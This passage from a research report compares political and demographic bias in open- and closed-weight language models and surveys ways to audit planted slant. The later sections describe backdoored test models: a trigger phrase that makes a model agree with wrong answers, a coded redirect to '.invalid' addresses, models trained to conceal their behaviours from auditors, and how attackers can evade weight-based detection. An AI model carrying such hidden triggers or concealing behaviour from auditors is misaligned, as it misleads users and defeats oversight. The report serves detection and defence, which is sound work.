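Slanted training text, such as the scripted news that Waight and colleagues traced, can't easily account for all the refusals. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. If Chinese models refused more because of weaker technology or different commercial aims, the gap should have stayed about the same.

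ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model. Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference, and they don't claim to have shown that regulation was the cause.

### What the Chinese rules require

Article 4 of China's August 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launch, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Pan and Xu, 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

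According to Colville, Yang and colleagues in *Guided Intelligence*, a report funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a company's filing includes its guidelines for labelling and vetting training data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. Ball and Hackemann add that the CAC reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A developer can use such a set to train refusals into the weights.

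The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for these services. Colville and colleagues count 31 criteria for a model's answers, and say that the accompanying sample questions treat promoting democracy in Taiwan as a threat to national unity. In its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

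The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. Pan and Xu therefore overstate the rule when they write that all models from China need approval before release. As worded, the exemption would let a company publish weights for foreign users alone without following Article 4. But a company that also serves the Chinese public may prefer to release one compliant version everywhere, as Ball and Hackemann suggest.

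The downloadable version of a model can be more restricted than the hosted version on some topics. Colville and colleagues tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by putting the same questions to the downloadable model, without internet access, and to the chatbot on the company's international website. The downloadable model kept close to official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan and religious freedom. The chatbot, which could search the web, gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions, it began an answer based on international sources and then replaced it with a refusal. Web search seems to have offset part of the slant in the weights, while a filter outside the model added censorship.

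### How Qwen speaks of China

Refusals are the easiest form of state-aligned framing to count, but a model can also favour a government by including some facts and omitting others. In early 2026 the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The model listed achievements in renewable energy and poverty reduction but left out the polls showing that views of China are broadly negative around the world.

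Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it answers. To learn how the model arrived at its answer, researcher Alex Colville began that reasoning for it with a sentence about needing to remember its fine-tuning on what to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with items such as keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. When Colville replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 listed using neutral and objective language instead.

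Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reported that the researchers got Qwen3 to lay out its "internal parameters". The test doesn't establish this, because Colville's sentence assumes that guidance exists, and a model that continues text will probably supply a list whether or not its developer wrote one. The comparison between countries is better evidence, since the same opening produced a different list for China. The China Media Project itself says the method is still being tested.

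Colville and colleagues also compared Qwen3 with its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Qwen3 defended the Chinese government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai or Hindi. The researchers asked each question only a few times, so these examples don't show how often the models respond this way.

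Third parties that build on a model can pass on its developer's slant without choosing it or adding their own. The Japanese company Abeja, for example, built a model on Qwen2.5 with government funding. When Colville and colleagues asked the model in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it presented the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials, and in one answer wrote that it was inclined to support that government's position.

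More recent tests show that Chinese regulation doesn't lead every developer to the same result. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions, so a study that counts only refusals would miss most of their slant. GLM-5.3 Flash, however, answered with a plain yes when asked in English whether China violates human rights. Models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told that a company in the United States was using them.

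Two companies with a commercial interest in the subject have published figures for this slant. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports a test by Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Interpretic AI, which publishes an altered Qwen with the censorship removed, put Pan and Xu's questions to the original Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. According to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), an article on anoni.net, another AI model judged 98 of its 113 answers on sensitive subjects to be censored. Interpretic didn't say which model acted as judge or whether people had checked its decisions. The figure isn't comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, which are based on a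 narrower measure.

The same article describes how the company Hirundo tested whether Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, favours some customers over others. Hirundo asked it to write the same web service many times, changing only the stated customer. Attackers could break into 70% of the versions for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. But Hirundo chose this task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, so the gap is more likely to be due to chance than the company's statistical tests suggest. Hirundo also sells repairs to open-weight models. It says it can't tell whether anyone caused the difference on purpose.

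### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own standards

The leading American developers say they train their models to be balanced. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes the heading "Don't have an agenda". Anthropic rewards Claude in training for answers that don't reveal a liberal or conservative identity. These are also deliberate choices about how a model should speak on politics, although the companies disclose them.

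OpenAI tests whether loaded questions draw biased replies from its models. Strongly worded liberal prompts drew more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles political questions.

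Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions for its paired-prompt test, so others can repeat it or change the grader. It also reported that two competitors, one of them Grok 4 with 96%, scored slightly higher than Claude for even-handedness, which makes the test harder to dismiss as advertising.

Both companies still chose their own topics and definitions, and a model trained to meet a company's idea of balance will tend to do well on a test based on the same idea. Both tests also use single questions and vary the slant of the request, whereas Timoneda kept the question the same and varied the user. A system could write equally good essays for both parties and still agree more readily with conservatives in conversation, so Grok 4's high score doesn't conflict with the later findings on Grok 4.3. Timoneda points out that neither company's published standards explain how a model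 should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

### Pressure from the US government

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order describes neutrality in general terms, but it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a harmful ideology.

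In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, sellers have to supply an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. The order discourages agencies from demanding weights, so officials who buy a closed model will depend largely on the seller's documents and the model's answers. If a seller fails to fix a violation, the government can end the contract and charge the seller for the cost of shutting the system down.

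Unlike Chinese law, which controls what companies may offer the public, these rules govern purchases, so a company can still sell the public a slanted model. But a developer that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Ball and Hackemann see the administration's demands as pressure on companies to follow its agenda. OpenAI and Anthropic published their balance tests in the four months after the order. The timing suggests that the order may have influenced them, but doesn't prove that it did.

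A second executive order, also from December 2025, went beyond purchasing. It criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers. It also told the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to truthful answers. In a dispute over such a law, somebody has to decide which of a model's answers are truthful, even on political questions with no agreed neutral answer.

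## Measured bias in open and closed models

Developers can build bias into either kind of model, and outsiders can compare the two by asking them the same questions. Political tests show no consistent difference between open and closed models. Closed models usually score somewhat better on tests of demographic stereotyping, but most of these studies compare large, expensive closed models with small open ones. All the scores below are for models as their developers released them.

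### Surveys of political opinion

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put US survey questions about elections, immigration, abortion and the two main parties to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. Thirty were open-weight and 13 were closed. They repeated each question ten times and counted the answers that favoured Democrats (D), Republicans (R) or neither. For most topics, they calculated a score as follows:

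score = (D − R)/N × (1 − H/1.58)

N is the number of answers. H is their entropy, which measures variety and ranges from 0, when all the answers are the same, to 1.58, when they split evenly three ways. Eight Democratic and two neutral answers give a direction score of 0.8, which the second factor reduces to 0.44. A score near zero can therefore mean that a model is neutral or that its answers are inconsistent.

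The 41 models with usable answers scored between −0.39 and 1.00 and averaged 0.23. Peng and colleagues labelled scores below 0 centre-right, scores from 0 to 0.4 centre-left, and scores above 0.4 left-leaning.

| Models | Centre-right | Centre-left | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Closed | 27% | 45% | 27% |

Openness had no significant effect on a model's category after the study controlled for region of origin and release date. But these percentages come from only 23 open models and 11 closed ones, so reclassifying one closed model would change a percentage for closed models by nine points. The results make a very large difference between open and closed models unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

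Whether a model is open or closed is a poor predictor of its individual score. For example, Google's open-weight Gemma 2 27B and 9B had the two lowest scores in the study (−0.39 and −0.37), while its closed Gemini 1.5 Pro had the third highest (0.80).

Peng and colleagues did find one difference, on less partisan topics such as climate change and discrimination. Closed models were significantly less likely to fall into a group labeled "Social Justice Oriented", which expressed unusually high concern about discrimination. The group had only five members, and none of them seems to have been closed, judging by the very large coefficient. If so, chance alone would produce that result about one time in eight.

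Barmettler cites this study for the finding that neither size nor openness predicts a model's political position, which matches its published results. In Barmettler's own data, from the Swiss voter questionnaire, the 26 open and 40 closed models also did not differ significantly in position (p = 0.87). A high p-value doesn't prove that two groups are the same, but the models were also tightly clustered. On the main left–right axis, their average distance from the centre of the Swiss parliament was 3.6 times the standard deviation between models, so any difference between open and closed models would be small compared with the lean they share. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined the arguments that models include and emphasise, and found that all eight models, open and closed, also fell on the libertarian left.

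These results fit the common-text view, but Barmettler considers post-training the most likely cause, because earlier studies found that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Chinese and Western models also gave similar answers to the German questions, although their developers presumably trained them on different mixtures of text. Developers who use similar methods to make their assistants helpful and harmless may give them similar politics without copying one another's data.

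### Grok's effect on the closed average

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models with role-play instead of a questionnaire. Its 20 scenarios cover subjects such as sanctuary cities and a higher minimum wage. Each has four stages, which press the model to react, weigh conflicting loyalties, name its non-negotiables before a deadline and say what it sacrificed. Three AI judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the answers for five liberal traits, such as egalitarianism, and five conservative ones, such as deference to authority. The weighted total runs from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

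The judges also scored a deliberately balanced answer and gave it 15.5 instead of zero. The last column of the table shows how far each model's average is from that figure.

| Model | Weights | Average score | Distance from the balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 24.8 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 28.4 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 29.1 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | −7.8 | 23.3 |
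| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 37.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama | Open | 38.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 235B (base) | Open | 25.7 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 235B (instruction-tuned) | Open | 26.1 | 10.6 |

The four closed models average 18.6 and the four open models 31.9, a gap of 13.3 points. Without Grok, the closed average rises to 27.4 and the gap shrinks to 4.5 points, so Grok alone accounts for about two-thirds of the original gap. DeepSeek and Llama account for the rest. Both versions of Qwen score within the range of Claude, Gemini and GPT.

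Even the smaller gap is uncertain. The paper's breakdown by trait gives different overall scores, which average 12.1 for the closed models, 22.3 for the open ones and 22.1 for the closed models without Grok. On those figures, excluding Grok removes almost all of the difference. The paper also gives Grok's overall score as −7.8, −17.8 and −22.7 in different places. Grok's results varied so much between scenarios that the −7.8 score doesn't differ significantly from zero.

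The closed models' lower average also doesn't show that they are less biased, because Grok's conservative answers cancel out some of the others' liberal ones. Grok is about as far from the balanced answer as Llama, on the opposite side. The average distance from the balanced answer, in either direction, is 14.8 points for the closed models and 16.4 for the open ones, which is hardly a difference. This calculation is rough because it depends on one control answer, but it comes closer to what a user would want to know, since someone who uses only Grok doesn't benefit from Claude leaning the other way.

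Open and closed models don't fall on opposite sides of individual issues either. Grok, Claude and one version of Qwen opposed a $25 minimum wage, while GPT supported it. DeepSeek joined Grok in opposing a carbon tax to fund green energy. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that a model in a role-play may be expressing its character's views, so these positions may not match the models' answers to plain questions.

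### Three tests of demographic bias

Closed models did better on average than open models in three studies of demographic bias. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that can read images. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 datasets on uses such as medicine, recruitment and translation. *LinguaMark* (Raval, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models questions about news photographs in 11 languages.

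| Test | Closed average | Open average | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirota and colleagues: stories | 18.99 | 29.29 | Lower |
| Hirota and colleagues: explanations | 4.49 | 4.71 | Lower |
| Hirota and colleagues: exam questions | 0.90 | 1.66 | Lower |
| HALF | 56.1 | 45.3 | Higher |
| LinguaMark | 12.7 | 15.2 | Lower |

Older tests for bias show a model a photograph and ask it to guess something about the person, such as whether she is a CEO or a secretary. Hirota and colleagues found that on four such tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100% of a sample of prompts and GPT-5 refused 49% to 97%. Open models often refused too. The researchers therefore attached the photograph as if it showed the user and made an unrelated request, asking for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. None of the models they checked refused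 any of a sample of these requests.

An unbiased model's answers shouldn't depend on the user's race or gender. In stories, GPT-4o more often made the main character a mechanic for male users and a nurse for female users. Differences between groups were scored from 0 (none) to 100 (the maximum). GPT-5 did better than most, but still scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race.

The closed models' advantage varied by task. It was largest for gender in stories, where they averaged 19.2 and the open models 34.6, although three open models scored lower than GPT-4o, which scored 26.3. For race in stories, all four closed models did better than every open one, but only 0.7 points separated the worst closed model from the best open one. In explanations, the two averages were almost the same. The exam result may mostly reflect ability, because models that did better on a general test of image understanding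 also showed much smaller gaps between groups on the exam questions.

Hirota and colleagues tested only four closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. They suggest that these companies reduce bias by monitoring their products and repeatedly improving them, but did not test that explanation.

HALF's gap of about 11 points depends heavily on which open models Mekky and colleagues included. Three of the four were Meta's Llama models with between one and eight billion weights. The fourth, the much larger DeepSeek V3, scored 52.1, which beats GPT-4.1 (47.6) but not the other three closed models. DeepSeek's worst result by far, 0.08 out of 1, came from a dataset that tests whether misleading cues lead a model to the wrong medical answer, which is cognitive rather than demographic bias. Without that dataset, DeepSeek would score about 57.5 and the four closed models would average about 55.5,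 based on the published scores.

Mekky and colleagues also report a gap of 22.8 points when all datasets count equally, without HALF's extra weight for high-stakes uses. But the equal-weight scores they list match each model's score on a single dataset, BBQ. Averaging all 12 datasets gives 55.4 for the closed models and 45.9 for the open ones, a gap of about 9.5 points.

A high fairness score can also hide poor performance, because a model that is usually wrong can be equally wrong for every group. On legal cases, the small Llama models scored 0.75 to 0.78 for fairness and the closed models 0.21 to 0.40. But the Llama models reached only 12% to 25% on the measure of accuracy, compared with 46% to 60% for the closed models, so they would be of little use to a court.

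LinguaMark found only small differences between closed and open models. The two closed models scored 11.9 (GPT-4o-mini) and 13.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the five open models scored between 13.9 and 15.7. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers. If its score is excluded, only 0.4 points separate Gemini from the best open model, Aya-Vision-8B. Raval and colleagues also report that they allowed open models longer answers and set their temperature, which controls the randomness of each answer, to 1, compared with 0 for closed models. They say they turned off random sampling for every model, in which case the temperature would have made no difference.

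None of these averages shows less bias in open models, so they don't support the transparency view. However, they don't measure what outsiders can do with a model after its release.

### Differences other than openness

The open models in these studies are usually much smaller than the closed ones, and size can affect political scores. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open-weight models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that German voters use to compare themselves with parties. They used each model's agreement with the parties to allocate seats in an imaginary parliament, then calculated how far the average seat was from the centre. Models with seven or eight billion weights leaned left by 9% on average, those with 32 billion by 14% and larger ones by 22%. A study that compared small open models with large closed ones could therefore make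 open models look more moderate. However, Peng and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among the open models they tested.

The effect of model size on measured stereotyping depends on how researchers pose the questions. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), larger open models showed significantly stronger bias in 9 of 15 results when the questions compared groups directly, but in only 1 of 15 when the questions presented each group separately.

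Bias scores also differ by release date. The same paper reports stereotype scores for models instructed to answer at random. On a test called StereoSet, where scores further from zero mean more bias, Qwen2.5 32B scored 34.7 and Qwen3 30B scored 32.4, while the newer Qwen3.5 27B scored −1.6 and Qwen3.6 35B scored −5.2. All four models are open and roughly similar in size. The difference between generations is larger than any gap in the table of demographic tests, though the scales aren't the same. Political scores show no such clear trend. Exler and colleagues found that Llama 3 leaned about three percentage points further left than Llama 2. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six moved in each direction.

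Developers also do very different amounts of post-training. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) measured how easily signs of authority change which research papers a model recommends. Susceptibility ranged from 17.4% for the closed GPT-5.4 to 49.2% for Llama 3.1. The three leading closed models did as well as or better than the open ones, which had only seven to nine billion weights. The paper attributes the gap to the leading models' more extensive post-training. Developers could give open-weight models the same training.

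Refusals can hide a bias or create the appearance of one. A model that would give Democratic-leaning answers to eight of ten questions and Republican-leaning answers to two would score 0.6. If it refused five of the eight, its score would fall to 0.2, although its underlying bias would be the same. This could affect comparisons between open and closed models, because the open models in the study by Peng and colleagues answered 76% of questions on average and the closed ones 45%.

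Researchers handle refusals differently. When a model wouldn't answer, Peng and colleagues told it to play a character that ignores its usual rules. They report that most models gave similar answers with and without this instruction. Barmettler excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the Smartvote questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84%. On the German referenda, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly every time when given short summaries but only 13% of the time when given the full official text, so changing the prompt could have kept it in the comparison.

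Mekky and colleagues counted refusals as unfairness. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.20 on a mental-health dataset, where it refused more than 6,200 prompts, often ones with words such as "minor" or "teenager". The penalty is partly justified, since refusing teenagers while helping adults is unequal treatment. But giving teenagers prejudiced answers is a different fault, and a single score doesn't distinguish the two.

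The filters and hidden instructions around closed models can affect their scores too. Khetan and Khetan quote a line from Grok's system prompt that allows the model to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer. Researchers usually test closed models through a programming interface, where such an instruction may not apply, so their results may not describe the app that most people use.

*Poli-Bias* tests only open-weight models and records the exact version of each. This avoids the problem of unannounced updates, but it also means the paper can't compare open models with closed ones. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes, covers eight open models and three closed ones, but it ran the closed ones on only 600 of its questions to save money.

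### A closer match

A fair comparison would pair open and closed models of similar ability, released at about the same time and ideally by the same developer, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and one of its closed models. Every model would get the same questions, instructions and temperature, and answer each question several times. The researchers would report refusals separately, grade answers with models from companies they weren't testing, and record when and through which host they accessed each model. Size and training budget would be the hardest to match, because developers of closed models rarely publish either.

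Barmettler's questionnaire study of political bias meets some of these conditions. Barmettler asked every model the same German questions through the same service, with the temperature at zero and a fixed answer format that needed no judge. But the models varied widely in size, and Barmettler collected the answers over 14 months.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made a closer comparison of open and closed models. In November 2026, they gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and asked how severe the pain was and whether to prescribe an opioid. The closed models were GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open ones ranged from a Llama with three billion weights to Beam, released the month before with 501 billion. Within each case, the researchers changed only the patient's race and sex, either stated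 or implied by a name, and compared each answer with the one for a white man. They collected all the answers within three days and fixed the host for each model. They also tested some models with step-by-step reasoning on and off, and measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt.

None of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 comparisons ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 pain scale. The opioid results were less precise and don't rule out a real difference. Answers varied far more between models than between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

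The match still wasn't perfect. The hosts of the closed models don't disclose the numerical precision at which they run them, and Claude's host didn't let the researchers fix the random seed, which would have made answers easier to compare. All three closed models are also cheaper versions, not their developers' strongest. Young and Matthews didn't compare open and closed models as groups, but they detected no demographic bias in either, so there was little difference to find.

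Young and Matthews' result is compatible with that of Hirota and colleagues because the tasks were so different. The models Hirota and colleagues tested showed far more bias in free-form stories (an average score of 27.2) than in multiple-choice exam questions (1.5). Young and Matthews asked for a rating, a choice of treatment and a one-sentence explanation, and did not analyse the explanation. Their result therefore applies to structured medical decisions, and the same models might still treat patients differently in a long conversation.

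## Finding an inserted slant

A slant that affects a model's ordinary answers is fairly easy to find by asking the derivative and the original the same questions and comparing their answers, as long as the questions cover the subjects the slant affects. This doesn't require access to the weights.

Routine testing can miss a slant that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue, such as a secret phrase, a narrow subject or a detail about the user. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the cue, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that question-and-answer audits mostly missed a narrow hidden loyalty to a politician.

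### Asking better questions

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 test models for comparing ways of uncovering hidden behaviour. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, with four versions per behaviour. Some favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some are sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Others flatter the user or promote themselves. The team also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked, because otherwise the test would be too easy.

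The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Using ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It reliably found behaviours that show in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. The scepticism about AI regulation was harder to find, and in one group of models the investigator identified it in only 1 of 16 attempts.

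The most successful tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. A helper model wrote many different openings, and the model under test continued each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in these continuations. Sheshadri and colleagues class this as a black-box tool because it uses only the model's output. But the tester must control the exact text the model receives, which closed chat services don't usually allow.

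Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about four percentage points. They helped in some cases. One tool, which lists the concepts active inside a model, pointed the investigator towards AI governance and criticism of government. With that hint, the investigator found the scepticism about regulation in 8 of 16 attempts. However, two of the tools that only generate varied prompts led to 15 successes out of 16 on the same model.

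The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored useful tools, followed false leads or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. It is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of internal access. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The success rates also overstate the investigator's ability in one respect. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, and the investigator could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed. Someone auditing a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a planted behaviour.

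### Reading the change in the weights

An auditor who has the weights of both the original model and the derivative can subtract one set from the other. The difference is exactly what the fine-tuning changed, including any planted behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know the cue that triggers it. However, it is hard to turn millions of numbers into something a reviewer can judge.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried this with Gemma 3 270M, a very small open-weight model that writes code. Bulut's script scores parts of the weight change from fine-tuning against every text fragment in the model's vocabulary and lists the most affected fragments in a one-page summary. An AI reviewer reads the summary, six example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, then decides whether the model does anything else that matters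 for security.

The planted behaviour was to write code that sent web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" when the prompt contained a secret phrase. One summary showed that the fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes used for comparison had this effect.

Bulut also gave the reviewer a different page, which compared the two models' outputs. For this page, a script ran both models on the six example tasks and listed the fragments that the altered model was more likely to write.

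| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weight summary | Flagged from the output comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Altered with a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean with a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The AI reviewer described the redirect correctly in all 40 models that it flagged from the weight summary. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, so its verdicts depended on that evidence. It also took the stated purpose into account, flagging only one altered model when that purpose allowed the redirect. However, the detections were mostly due to the summary, since a simple script that read it also flagged 40 altered models. The script wrongly flagged 26 clean models too, but Bulut couldn't show that the AI reviewer was better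 overall.

The adapters had learned the redirect, but they changed only the model's attention matrices. The more informative half of the summary comes from a component they left unchanged. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for political slant, because adding one with an adapter takes little compute, and Agiza and colleagues used adapters this way. The output comparison worked much better on adapters. The auditor doesn't need to know the secret phrase, because the planted ending became more likely even in ordinary tasks.

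Bulut's figures don't apply directly to slant. The redirect replaces one word with another in a predictable place. A planted falsehood, or a habit of recommending one company, might leave a similar trace. But a political slant affects which arguments a model chooses and how it weighs them, so it may not stand out in any single row. Even for code, the weight summary worked best on the kind of change Bulut designed it to show. The reviewer missed all 12 models that changed a single character of the address, and flagged only 2 of 16 models with types of harmful change that another AI had proposed.

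The output comparison should be easier to adapt, since an auditor could replace the coding tasks with political questions. Bulut didn't test this. The auditor would also have to know how much fine-tuning changes the answers when no one is trying to insert a slant, because Kamal and colleagues found that training on neutral text can shift political scores.

False alarms would matter more on a sharing platform than they did in the experiment. Suppose one in 100 uploads contains a backdoor that this method detects as well as it detected the redirect. Out of 10,000 uploads, the reviewer using the weight summary would flag about 85 of the 100 altered models and about 217 of the 9,900 clean ones. Almost three-quarters of the warnings would be wrong, so somebody would still have to investigate each one.

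### Reading the cue itself

A second study from November 2026 looks for the cue that triggers a behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a planted phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the models agreed with whatever answer the user suggested, even a wrong one.

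A model that has learned to react to a phrase must have changed how it processes the words in that phrase. For every fragment k in the vocabulary, Khilar takes x(k), the list of numbers that represents the fragment at a given layer, and multiplies it by the weight change ΔW:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The double bars mean the length of the resulting list, so s(k) is large if the fine-tuning strongly changed how that layer responds to the fragment. By itself this score is almost useless. Any fine-tune of the same model tends to affect the same fragments, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with the scores for the same fragment in clean fine-tunes:

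z(k) = (s(k) − average clean score for k) / standard deviation of clean scores for k

The method leaves out punctuation and very short fragments, then ranks the rest by their highest z across several early layers. In all 14 ordinary cases, on two kinds of model, the top fragment was part of the planted phrase. For "Quartz ledger:", the top fragment in a vocabulary of 49,152 was "ledger". An auditor can then try likely phrases containing that word and see what the model does.

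Agreeing with a user's mistakes is closer to political slant than redirecting web traffic is. But this method can only find a slant that depends on particular words, so it would miss a model that leans left or right in every conversation. The models were also tiny, with at most about half a billion weights. And an attacker who knows the formula can train a model so that the cue no longer comes first, which Khilar showed doesn't weaken the backdoor.

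### When there is no trusted original

Both methods require an original model that the auditor trusts. The Khilar method also needs about five clean fine-tunes of it. These methods suit third-party slant because the developer's original is usually available to download. They don't help with a slant the developer put into the first release, since there is no earlier version to compare it with. If the developer also publishes the model as it was before post-training, a comparison can show what post-training changed, but it wouldn't reveal slant from the pre-training text, which would be in both versions.

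Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, partly avoid this condition by making their own reference model. They take a public model that they assume is clean, which need not be the original, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the cue, so the reference model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not what it does when the cue is present. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and look for groups where the models' internal activity differs unusually.

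One test model in the study favoured redistributing wealth, but only if the user claimed a connection to the federal government and also asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions stood out from ordinary ones by 7.0 standard deviations, and similar prompts that didn't quite meet them stood out by 3.7. The second figure is useful because an auditor who doesn't know the cue may still come close to it by chance. But this backdoor gave the weakest signal on that measure of the eight backdoors in the study.

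Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two released models from China. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out by 5.0 standard deviations in Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.9 or 1.8 in DeepSeek 7B, depending on the measure. They don't conclude that either developer planted anything, because their comparison can't distinguish a deliberate choice from another effect of post-training. The method also can't find a slant that shows in ordinary answers, because the copy would learn it along with everything else. An auditor would need to look for that kind of slant by questioning the model normally.

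Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models, which looks for traces of an attacker's training examples that the model has memorised. According to Khilar, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation, so the scanner may miss some backdoors.

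Another option is to compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a program to describe the internal activity of two models with a single list of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. They reserved part of the list for features found in only one model. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

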